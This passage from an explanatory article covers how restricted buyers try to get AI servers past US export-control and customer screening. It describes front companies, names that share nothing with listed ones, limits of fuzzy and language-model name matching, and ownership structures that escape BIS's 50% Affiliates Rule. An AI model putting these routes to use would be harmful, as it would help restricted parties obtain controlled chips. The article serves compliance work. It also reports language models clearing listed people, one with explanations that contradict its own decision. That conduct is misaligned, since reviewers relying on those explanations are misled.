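# Evasion of export-control and know-your-customer screening through changed names and intermediaries

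## What do export-control and customer checks look for, and who carries them out?

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of certain goods, software and technology to foreign buyers. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian products that also have military uses, including the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Some buyers need a licence to obtain these products lawfully, and BIS often refuses to grant one. Such a buyer can try ordering under another name or through another company. The seller's checks then mostly determine whether the order goes through, and the seller is a private firm that relies largely on what the buyer has told it.

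In an invented example, a company called Lantern wants a large batch of AI servers. Lantern is on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. Brook, a small trading firm in a third country, appears on no list. It orders the servers from an American manufacturer, names itself as the end user (the party that will finally use the goods) and plans to pass them to Lantern. Brook is a front company because it poses as the real buyer while acting for someone else. The handover to Lantern is diversion, which means moving goods from the declared user or destination to one that BIS has not authorised.

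### The facts that decide whether a sale needs a licence

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does (arranging finance or freight for a weapons programme, for instance). The exporter classifies the item itself by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of controlled items. It can ask BIS for a ruling but doesn't have to, and if it classifies the item wrongly, it is still responsible for failing to get a required licence. Each entry gives the reasons the item is controlled. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination on a country chart, where an X means the shipment needs a licence.

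An item may need a licence even if its cell on the chart is empty. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions, and only the first three depend on the catalogue and the chart. The other seven concern activities and generally apply to every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that the catalogue doesn't list. One of them forbids unlicensed exports to prohibited end users or for prohibited end uses. So a product that could go to most buyers in a country without a licence may need one if the recipient is on the Entity List. As an example of a prohibited end use, BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* cites making chemical and biological weapons. An exporter who knows that an item will be used for this needs a licence, regardless of the item or country.

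A false statement about any one of these facts can therefore defeat the control. Brook can tell the truth about the product, the price, and its own name and address, but it has to misstate who will use the servers and, if Lantern is in a different country, where they will end up. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* bans false statements made "indirectly through any other person", so Brook commits a violation even if it never speaks to an American official and a manufacturer copies its answers into export papers in good faith. Brook would also have to report any later change in the facts, because its statement stays in force. Anyone who breaks the rules wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, although the authorities would first have to take Brook's owners into custody.

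### Licence, screening and customer check

Vetting a buyer involves at least three separate checks, which different people carry out using different information.

The government decides whether to grant a licence. An application names the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (an agent that takes delivery along the way), the ultimate consignee and the end user. The interagency Operating Committee for licensing, as BIS defines it, has voting members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, among others, and a non-voting member from the CIA. The committee is better informed than an exporter's sales department, but BIS normally receives an application only if the exporter has concluded that it needs a licence. BIS can also notify an exporter that a particular sale needs one. An exporter that concludes it doesn't need a licence enters the code "NLR", for "no license required", in its export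 filing and ships the goods.

An exporter of AI servers may need to apply for a licence because of the destination alone. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as new licence destinations, with an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States. If Brook is in one of those countries, officials can examine it before the servers leave, but at least part of what they read will still be Brook's own account of itself. The regulations provide for a supporting statement from the buyer's side, which both the ultimate consignee and the purchaser sign, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text.

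Exporters do the screening themselves, usually with software, by comparing names and addresses with government lists. Screening checks only whether a party is on a list. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (2024) "strongly recommends" screening both the name and the address, but the binding rule is that the exporter must not ship to a listed party without the licence that the listing requires.

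A know-your-customer (KYC) check is wider than list screening. The exporter tries to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Screening correctly clears Brook because Brook is on no list, and only an inquiry into its business could reveal Lantern.

BIS expects banks as well as exporters to screen their customers. It recommends that banks check their customers and, where appropriate, their customers' customers against lists of firms that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. But banks are also private firms, and they see payments rather than orders.

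### The lists

Five lists do most of the work in screening. BIS keeps four of them and the Treasury keeps the fifth.

| List | Who is on it | What a match means for the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Foreign parties that pose a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy interests, and some addresses without a name | The exporter needs a licence for the items that the entry specifies, with almost no exceptions |
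| Military End-User List | Foreign parties that BIS has identified as military end users | The exporter needs a licence for a specified set of items |
| Unverified List | Parties whose bona fides BIS has been unable to verify | The exporter cannot use licence exceptions, and must obtain a statement from the party before shipping items that need no licence |
| Denied Persons List | People and firms that have lost their export privileges | Nobody may deal with them in a way that violates the denial order |
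| Specially Designated Nationals List | Parties under Treasury sanctions | Treasury rules may forbid the sale; the EAR also require a licence for entries under certain sanctions programmes |

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who goes on the Entity List. Under BIS's rules for the list, the licence requirement applies when a listed company has any of several roles in the transaction, including purchaser, consignee and end user. Lantern would therefore still trigger it by paying for the servers openly and having them delivered to Brook. The list includes some addresses without company names, either because several listed companies share the address or because BIS knows of a problem there but doesn't have a name. The licence requirement for such an address applies to any company located there.

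Exporters rarely search the lists one by one. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List*, a free search tool from another part of the Commerce Department, combines them with several more from State and the Treasury. OpenSanctions' *BIS Denied Persons List (DPL)*, a page in a database of restricted parties, puts the combined list at 24,187 entities. The tool updates every morning and can return near matches as well as exact ones. After a match, the user must find out whether the party is the one listed, and then check the official publication for the restriction, which may range from a flat prohibition to a closer look at the end use.

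A customer may be restricted even if its name matches no list. BIS warns that the Military End-User List is not exhaustive, so exporters must determine for themselves whether an unlisted customer meets the definition of a military end user. Name checks can also miss companies owned by listed parties. BIS has tried to narrow that gap with its Affiliates Rule, which is suspended until January 10, 2027.

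### Red flags and the duty to inquire

A red flag is a circumstance that suggests the goods may be headed for the wrong user, use or place. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter that has noticed nothing abnormal may generally rely on what the customer has said and repeat it in its own documents, with no general duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then reconsider everything it knows before going ahead. If the explanation is satisfactory, the sale can proceed. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the order or put the facts before BIS, for example in a licence application.

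The guidance gives 29 examples and does not present them as a complete list. The older ones could apply to almost any trade. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, and a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Later additions draw on experience with chips and chipmaking equipment. Two of them involve new customers: one has senior managers who overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, and the other asks for a product that the supplier had designed or modified for a customer now on that list.

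Resellers make these checks harder. In ordinary commerce, a distributor has good reason to keep its customers' names from its supplier, which might otherwise sell to them directly. The Census Bureau collects US export filings, and its guidance *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee* (2023) accepts that a foreign buyer may refuse to name its end users, though asking still shows due diligence. BIS is stricter about advanced computing items. If it is unclear who will ultimately own or use them, and a supplier of such items would typically know, the exporter must find out before proceeding. Had Brook presented itself as a reseller, the manufacturer would have had to ask who was behind the order. Brook avoids that question by claiming to be the end user, but the claim raises the question of why a small trading firm wants so many AI servers.

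The guidance bars exporters from trying to protect themselves by avoiding information about a sale, under the heading "Do not self-blind". A firm may not, for instance, tell its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the product is going. It also cannot excuse itself by saying that one department didn't know what another knew, since what one employee knows can count as the whole company's knowledge.

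Still, exporters have a duty to inquire only when they come across a red flag. A front company with a plausible history and consistent answers may not raise one, and the guidance then allows the exporter to accept what the company says.

### What counts as knowing

Several of the prohibitions apply only to an exporter who "knows" something. BIS defines knowledge more broadly than in everyday use, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. Suppose the manufacturer's sales manager suspects that Brook is buying for somebody else and decides not to ask. The manager does not know about Lantern for certain, but the decision not to ask is evidence of knowledge under the EAR.

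BIS has recently made more use of this wider half of the definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a commentary on enforcement, describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had "reason to know", and calls it an escalation that BIS had signalled in three rounds of guidance and in a $5.8 million settlement that August. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the May 2025 round, on AI chips, warned that supplying chips to a foreign data centre may require a licence when the chips will train AI models for companies headquartered in China, because such models could be used for military-intelligence or weapons purposes.

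The standard has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU points out that US anti-bribery law uses the same standard, largely for bribes that companies pay through agents. The comparison is a good one because in those cases, too, a company deals with an intermediary and later says it did not know what the intermediary was doing.

In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and replacing the words "high probability", but the definition in force contains neither change. "Reason to know" appears in it only as another term for "knowledge". The test is therefore still what this exporter knew or deliberately avoided finding out. An exporter who was merely slow to notice has a better argument than one who avoided finding out, but it is hard to say how often that argument would succeed, since the evidence for the two can look much alike.

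Some violations do not require knowledge. The first on BIS's list is doing what the EAR prohibit, with no mention of the exporter's state of mind. On a plain reading, a manufacturer that Brook has fooled completely has still exported to Lantern without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), liability under the Affiliates Rule is strict, and lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. Criminal punishment, however, requires wilfulness.

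For data centres that give customers remote access to chips, the November 2026 rule puts more of the burden on the supplier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information about its customers, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve. Katten goes further, saying that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use.

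### What the checks can establish about Brook

Suppose that the manufacturer does everything BIS recommends, and that it also applies for a licence because of where Brook is.

| Check | What it can establish | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by the manufacturer | Whether Brook, its address and the freight forwarder are on a list | That Brook has named every party to the deal |
| KYC check by the manufacturer | Brook's registration, officers, website and line of business, and whether the order suits such a firm | Who is really behind the purchase, and who will use the servers |
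| Licence decision by the government | All of the above, plus anything the agencies already hold on Brook | Brook's signed account of the end use, unless an agency has reason to doubt it |

Lantern is on the Entity List, so a search for its name would find it. But nobody searches for that name, because the names come from the order, which Brook wrote without mentioning Lantern. The KYC check has the best chance of catching this, but the research BIS suggests for a doubtful match is fairly modest. The exporter compares names, addresses, corporate officers, business activities and contact details, which it may find on the company's website or through an internet search. This could reveal a connection if Brook and Lantern share an office, which BIS treats as a red flag, or have a director in common, but it would not reveal a private agreement between them. The most important claim is that Brook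 will keep the servers and use them itself. Before shipment, the manufacturer and the government can only judge how likely that is, because it depends on what happens after delivery.

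## How does screening software match names, and why can a changed name pass?

Screening software raises an alert when a name on an order is similar enough to a name on one of the government's lists. A program that accepted only exact matches would miss a listed company because of a stray comma, so most programs use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two strings of characters are. This works fairly well as long as the order contains some form of the listed company's name. Brook's order for Lantern doesn't contain any form of it, so looser matching won't help.

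### Cleaning and transliteration

Screening software standardizes text before comparing it. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, describes a routine that puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces 17 common abbreviations in company names and 37 in addresses with full words, so that "Ltd" and "Limited" come out the same. Replacing abbreviations can also introduce errors, because "St" usually stands for "street" but stands for "saint" in "St. Mary's Lane".

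Names from other scripts are harder to match because countries follow different conventions for transliteration, which means spelling a name in another alphabet. One Arabic name may appear as "Abd al-Rahman" on a sanctions list and as "Abdurrahman" in a Turkish bank's records. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested this with 12,200 invented bank customers, 1,200 of whom stood for real people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy matching found all of these people whose names were spelled exactly as listed, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling. Adding an embedding model, which turns each name into a row of numbers so that related names lie close together, increased the share to 74%. The software raised no alert for the other 26%, so no reviewer would see them. The problem is common because, according to Allen and Hatfield,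 most names on the Treasury's sanctions lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

### Scoring a pair of names

After cleaning the text, the software gives each pair of names a similarity score, often from 0 to 100. The best-known measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. The International Trade Administration's search tool for the combined US lists uses a measure of this kind. The agency gives the example of "star", which is one change away from "stir", "stars" and "tar".

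To calculate it, let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of one name and the first $j$ letters of the other. Building a name from nothing, or deleting it entirely, takes one change per letter, so $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from the values for shorter pieces:

$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}d(i-1,j)+1\\ d(i,j-1)+1\\ d(i-1,j-1)+c\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 0 if letter $i$ of the first name equals letter $j$ of the second, and 1 otherwise. The top line covers deleting a letter, the middle line inserting one, and the bottom line keeping or replacing one. A common way to turn the final distance $d$ into a score is $100(1-d/L)$, where $L$ is the length of the longer name.

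Suppose that a company called Eastern, which is unrelated to Lantern, places an order. The two names differ only in their first and third letters. Changing one name into the other takes at least two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Both names have seven letters, so the score is $100(1-2/7)$, or about 71.

Jaro-Winkler similarity counts the letters that two names share at roughly the same positions, subtracts for shared letters that are out of order, and adjusts for the length of the names. It then adds a bonus if the names begin with the same letters, so a difference near the end lowers the score less than one at the start.

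Other programs compare names by sound. The usual method, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and a few other letters, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound alike. Screening software from GOLDPoint Systems converts both the customer's name and the listed name to such codes. The *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a free service of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), compares names by both letters and sound.

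The table shows how three names on orders compare with "Lantern", whose own Soundex code is L536.

| Name on the order | Edit distance | Edit-distance score | Jaro-Winkler score | Soundex code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanterne | 1 | 87.5 | 97.5 | L536 |
| Eastern | 2 | 71.4 | 81.0 | E236 |
| Brook | 7 | 0 | 0 | B620 |

The methods compare names by spelling and sound, and companies with no shared ownership can have names that are close in both. Lanterne could well be Lantern's French branch, but an Italian restaurant supplier called Lanterna would get the same figures in every column.

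### The threshold and the false alerts

OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert, and leaves the choice to each firm's assessment of its risks. Allen and Hatfield treat thresholds from 80 to 95 as realistic. With edit distance and a threshold of 85, Lanterne and Lanterna would both raise an alert, but Eastern would not.

A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives (forbidden requests that the seller lets through) and more false positives (innocent requests that the seller stops). The false positives are usually far more numerous because listed parties are rare. Suppose a firm handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 100 involve a listed party. Its software catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, or about 111 false alerts for every true one. The table adds two other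 settings, also with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Listed parties caught | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts | Listed parties missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 3% | 98 | 2 | 29,997 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | 30 | about 2,000 |

Going from the high threshold to the low one catches 28 more listed parties, and it costs nearly 28,000 more false alerts.

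People then review the alerts. OFAC tells them to read the complete list entry, not just the name, and judge how good the match is. In banks, a first reviewer typically clears the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to an investigator. At five minutes per alert, the 10,089 alerts at the medium threshold would take about 840 hours to review. A reviewer who cleared all of them unread would be right 99.1% of the time but would let 90 listed parties through. Reviewers are unlikely to stay fully attentive under these conditions, and even perfect ones would miss the 10 parties that raised no alert.

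Most customers never notice the screening, but anyone whose name resembles a listed one may face a delay at every order. A higher threshold does not help a customer whose name is identical to the listed one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different fathers and different national identity numbers. A rule-based matching program scored the pair 0.98 out of 1.

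This calculation matters most to banks and to distributors of cheap parts. At the same 1% rate, a manufacturer that receives 3,000 orders a year for AI servers would get about 30 false alerts. It could set its threshold low and investigate every alert carefully, but it would still clear Brook.

### Names that share nothing

Brook scores 0 against Lantern on both measures in the table above, so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag every customer the manufacturer has. Similarity scores can only detect variants of a listed name, and a front company's name may be unrelated to any name on the list.

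*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) shows how severe this limit is even among companies that aren't hiding. Suppliers to the US government report their ultimate parent company when they register. Gupta used these reports to build a test of 54,864 pairs of company names, some from the same corporate family and some not, and sorted the pairs by how much the names had in common. The best spelling-based method found 100% of the family links where the two names were identical, 49.9% where they shared a distinctive word, and 4.2% where they shared none. An embedding model found 4.7% of the links in that last group. The data includes the link between Heico and Blue Aerospace, which Heico owns, a fact that appears in a corporate filing but can't be inferred from the names.

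In a large database, screening can miss a link before the comparison step. Gupta's full roster of 114,230 companies would make 6.5 billion pairs, too many to compare, so programs first select the pairs that look worth comparing. Gupta tried seven ways of doing this, including one that ignored names and used only location. Together they picked out 6.8% of the links between companies with no distinctive word in common. The rest never reach the comparison software, so improving that software would not help find them.

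Some of these links might be errors in the suppliers' reports. Gupta checked 794 of them against the lists of subsidiaries that American companies file with the securities regulator, and confirmed 64.2%. A diligent exporter could have found those confirmed links in public records. There may be no public record of a front company's links, which would make it harder to match than any company in Gupta's data.

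BIS can put Brook on the Entity List once it learns what Brook has been doing, and from then on the software will find Brook's name. By then Lantern may be buying through a new company.

### Addresses without names

BIS introduced address-only entries on the Entity List in a June 2024 rule to counter this replacement of companies. BIS (2024) explained that shell companies, which have no employees, premises or reputation to lose, can easily dissolve and start again under another name. They still need somewhere to receive post and goods, and often get it from a corporate service provider, a firm that rents out business addresses and handles paperwork. Listing the provider by name would achieve little, because export documents give its address but don't usually name it.

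The first eight entries were Hong Kong addresses that BIS associated with significant shipments of sensitive goods to Russia. Any company at these addresses now needs a licence for items on the Commerce Control List and some others, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added four more addresses that November. The restrictions also affect any honest business that uses a listed address.

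To search for one of these entries in the government's combined list, an exporter leaves the name field blank, turns off fuzzy name matching and types in the address. BIS's *Address Screening* (2024) counts two addresses as a match even if one says "Road" and the other "Street", their room numbers are written differently, or one omits the building's name but is otherwise detailed enough. If a spelling variation keeps an exporter from confidently ruling out a match, the exporter must treat the addresses as the same.

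Software built around names does not handle address-only Entity List entries well. The Treasury's tool applies fuzzy logic only to the name field. *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) reports that a compliance manager at Hewlett Packard told a meeting that staff would have to screen "every single order" by hand until the company had a technical solution. A BIS official replied that the entries were meant to "get at the shell company problem".

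According to BIS's February 2026 *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, Teledyne, whose subsidiary makes thermal cameras, contacted its software vendor soon after the rule came out to confirm that the program would cover the new entries. The vendor said it knew about them and was working on it. Between June and December 2024, the subsidiary made eight shipments to one of the listed Hong Kong addresses without a licence. An employee first noticed an alert for the address in February 2025, and the company reported itself to BIS. It paid a $1 million penalty, which also covered eleven unrelated violations. The address on the orders was undisguised and on the list the whole time, but the software apparently did not yet cover this new kind of entry.

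Address entries make a name change less useful to a shell company that stays at the same address. They don't help detect Brook if it has its own office that BIS doesn't know about.

### Do language models match names better?

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models make fewer mistakes than fuzzy matching. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses in ten countries from the Treasury's lists as of March 2025. They paired each with four other strings: an identical one, an obviously different one, a variant with the same meaning, and a near miss with a different meaning. In their fictitious example, "ABC International Ltd." should match "ABC Int'l Limited" but not "A&C International LLC". GPT-4o, which was not among the models tested, helped write the variants and near misses in small batches, and the researchers reviewed them. Each method made 2,756 comparisons.

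Researchers tested a larger and a smaller language model from each of four developers (Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon), asking for a match score from 0 to 100. They compared the models with older techniques, including edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a weighted combination of several fuzzy methods, which did best of the older techniques. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than this combination and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models found just as many, with 80% fewer false positives. The fuzzy methods gave variants and near misses about the same average score. The language models' scores were mostly below 10 or above 90, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

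However, the models were much slower than the fuzzy methods. The larger models took three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one customer against all 24,187 entities on the combined US list, one after another, would take about three hours.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade that accepts exact matches at once, rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45, accepts those above 98, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the time for 400 comparisons from 180 seconds to 99, or to 49 with the fastest of the larger models, and accuracy hardly changed. They cite the expense of running the models as an obstacle, but they don't give dollar figures or estimate how many hours of review the models would save, so the study doesn't show whether a firm would save money.

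The improvement in accuracy is large, but it may not carry over fully to real orders. Half of the comparisons in the test were true matches, against one in 10,000 in the example above. If the 92% reduction held there, the 9,999 false alerts would fall to about 800, still eight or nine for every true one. The study also left out personal names, and all ten countries use the Roman alphabet. In addition, it defines a match more strictly than BIS does. The instructions to the models give "50 Anson Rd." and "50 Anston St." as an example of two different addresses, but an exporter following BIS's guidance on near matches would probably have to treat them as the same. Some of the false positives that the models avoided may be alerts that BIS wants exporters to investigate.

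Work from 2026 confirms that language models raise fewer false alerts, but also shows that some of them miss more listed parties. Smith and colleagues tested language models and OpenSanctions' rule-based program on samples of record pairs that OpenSanctions analysts had compared by hand. They scored the programs by F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The rule-based program scored 91.3% and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0%. Answering "match" every time would have scored 87%. The rule-based program wrongly matched 14.1% of the pairs and missed a true match in only 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, wrongly matched 0.6% and missed 6.1%. In sanctions screening, a miss can mean an illegal sale, and OpenSanctions deliberately sets its own program to report too many matches.

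Huyut found a milder form of the same problem in November 2026, using three open models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models did the first reviewer's job of clearing alerts. They passed between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people per 1,000 customers to the next stage, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates of birth. But they also cleared about 2% of the listed people, while the rule cleared none after Huyut excluded some faulty test cases. One model often wrote that the name was a variant and the date compatible, then cleared the customer anyway, so a supervisor who read only the explanation would have missed the mistake. Huyut concludes that a rule should compare the dates and that human reviewers should check a sample of the alerts a model has cleared.

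Other scripts remain a weak point for these models too. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person (such as a birth name and a pseudonym), and asked in Marathi whether they were the same person. The model matched 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. Much of this was again due to the threshold. Adding one fixed number to the model's score raised its average accuracy on Devanagari pairs from 53% to 88%, with same-person and different-person pairs weighted equally.

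Language models can also use more than the name. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares this to the way friends identify which Stephen they mean by mentioning his school or a former girlfriend rather than his tax number. Such context should help to separate Lanterna from Lantern. It may sometimes reveal a connection too, since a large model's training data could include the fact that Heico owns Blue Aerospace, but it could not include a front company registered last month. Brook and Lantern are different companies, so to find out whether one is buying for the other, the manufacturer needs evidence beyond their names, of the kind a KYC check looks for.

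## How can a restricted company buy through one that is not on a list?

Ownership is the most obvious link between two companies whose names have nothing in common. Suppose that Lantern founded Brook and owns all its shares, instead of having only a private agreement with it. The screening software would still clear Brook, and that result would generally be correct under the rules in force in December 2026. Brook is a separate legal person with its own name and registration, and Lantern's place on the Entity List doesn't extend to it. If Brook meant to keep the servers, and no control on the destination or end use applied, the manufacturer could sell to it without a licence. That sale would still be illegal if the servers were going on to Lantern.

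BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, but suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

### Why a subsidiary did not count as listed

In the Federal Register notice that introduced the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS calls its older approach the "legally distinct" standard. A listing covered the named company and any part of it in the same country that was not legally separate. This included a branch, even one trading under another name, but not a subsidiary, which is a separate company, unless BIS had listed it too. Most listings also applied in only one country. If BIS had listed a company in China, the listing did not cover its sales office in Malaysia, although an exporter still needed a licence if it had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese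 company.

BIS doesn't explain in the notice why it chose this standard. It probably did so because it lists a party based on "specific and articulable facts" about that party, and a subsidiary may have done nothing wrong. BIS still reasons this way about other lists. It did not extend the Affiliates Rule to subsidiaries of companies on the Unverified List because it may never have tried and failed to verify the subsidiaries themselves. It also did not extend the rule to companies owned by people and firms under denial orders, because a separate procedure for adding related parties to those orders gives the related parties notice and a chance to respond.

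The standard was weak because a listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could list it. BIS says it often had to publish new rules just to add affiliates of companies it had already listed, and that more affiliates could appear afterwards.

### The 50% test

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold 50% or more of it, alone or together, directly or through other companies. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, on the Military End-User List, and under the Treasury sanctions programmes that also carry EAR licence requirements. It does not cover entries that list only an address, so a company does not become restricted because its parent rents an office at a listed address.

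The test works by repetition. Let $R$ be the set of restricted parties, which at first contains only the listed ones. A foreign company joins $R$ if

$$\sum_{i\in R} s_i \ge 50\%$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the company that party $i$ holds directly. Each company that joins may bring in others that it partly owns, so the exporter repeats the test until no more join.

If two listed companies own part of Brook, Lantern with 30% and Harbour with 20%, the rule covers Brook because their stakes total 50%. If BIS's terms for the two owners differ, Brook gets the stricter ones. For example, Lantern's entry might require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse, while Harbour's might require one only for items on the Commerce Control List, with BIS deciding case by case. The manufacturer must then treat Brook as it would treat Lantern, and this would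 still be true if the two owners' stakes were swapped. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, gives a more extreme example in which a company on the Entity List holds 2% and one on the Military End-User List holds 48%, and the Entity List company's terms apply.

In the next case, Lantern owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of Brook. Lantern's economic share of Brook is $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%, but the test doesn't multiply shares. The holding company joins $R$ because Lantern owns half of it, and Brook joins because the holding company owns half of Brook. BIS gives this example in its published answers to exporters' questions. If the chain had three more companies, each owning half of the next, Lantern's economic share of Brook would be about 3%, and the rule would still cover Brook.

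The same method can also leave out a company in which Lantern has a large stake. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) describes a structure in which, using the names here, Lantern owns 49% of the holding company, the holding company owns 60% of Brook, and Lantern owns the other 40% of Brook directly. Lantern's economic share of Brook is $0.49 \times 0.6 + 0.4$, or about 69%. But the holding company is never added to $R$, so only the direct 40% counts. The Treasury has said that its version of the rule does not cover a company like Brook. BIS hasn't said so explicitly, but Davis Polk expects it to take the same view because it modelled its test on the Treasury's.

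Finally, suppose Lantern owns 49% of Brook and appoints its whole board. Lantern can then decide what Brook buys and where the servers go, but the rule depends on ownership, not control, so it does not automatically cover Brook. The manufacturer still has to inquire, because BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag. The committee that manages the Entity List can also add Brook by name.

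| Who owns Brook | Lantern's economic share | Does the Affiliates Rule cover Brook? |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern 30%, Harbour 20%, unlisted owners the rest | 30% | Yes |
| A holding company 50%, with Lantern owning 50% of the holding company | 25% | Yes |
| Lantern 49%, with the right to appoint the board | 49% | No, but the exporter must inquire |
| A holding company 60%, with Lantern owning 49% of it; Lantern 40% directly | 69% | Probably not, but the exporter must inquire |
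| An independent trader 100% | 0% | No |

The rule does not apply to US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party. A Californian subsidiary of Lantern could buy the servers as a domestic customer. It would need a licence to send them to Lantern abroad, so the control would depend on the subsidiary's own compliance.

### When the exporter does not know the share

BIS added Red Flag 29 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance to cover exporters who know that a listed party owns part of a customer but don't know how much. They must find out the percentage. If they can't, they need a licence on the terms that apply to the listed owner, unless a licence exception is available. The application has to name the listed owners and explain how the exporter tried to establish their share and why it couldn't. If BIS finds during its review that the share is below 50%, it returns the application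 and says that no licence is required.

Red Flag 29 does not apply if the exporter has found no sign of a listed owner. The exporter may then ship, but at its own risk, because liability under the rule is strict. BIS therefore speaks of "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership of other parties to the transaction". This is a big change from the ordinary guidance, which lets an exporter rely on what a customer says until something looks wrong. Davis Polk reads this duty as an expectation that exporters will collect and analyse ownership information in all or nearly all cases, even though BIS says compliance programmes can be "risk-based".

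### Six weeks in force

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but a temporary general licence was to delay it until December 1 for most sales to close US allies. BIS suspended the rule before that date. The United States had agreed to the suspension on October 30, at a summit in Busan, South Korea, in return for a pause in China's new export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China also promised general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

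BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, as a concession to China, but the suspension covers affiliates of listed companies from every country, as Freshfields' *BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule expanding end-user export controls for one year* points out. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the whole rule to return automatically a year later. In September 2026 the United States and China extended their truce by two months, and on November 9, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule and has yet to consider the public comments on it. The rule will return after January 10 unless BIS acts first. National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining chip in the trade talks, so the date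 is hard to rely on.

While the rule is suspended, the legally distinct standard applies again, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. Lawyers disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that their duty under it continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the suspension, in which BIS removes "all changes" that the rule made and names the part of the EAR that contains the red flags. The disagreement may matter little in practice. Even under the older guidance, a manufacturer that learns of a Lantern stake in Brook has good reason to ask where the servers are going. But if it gets a satisfactory answer, it no longer needs a licence just because the stake is large.

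### The Treasury's older rule

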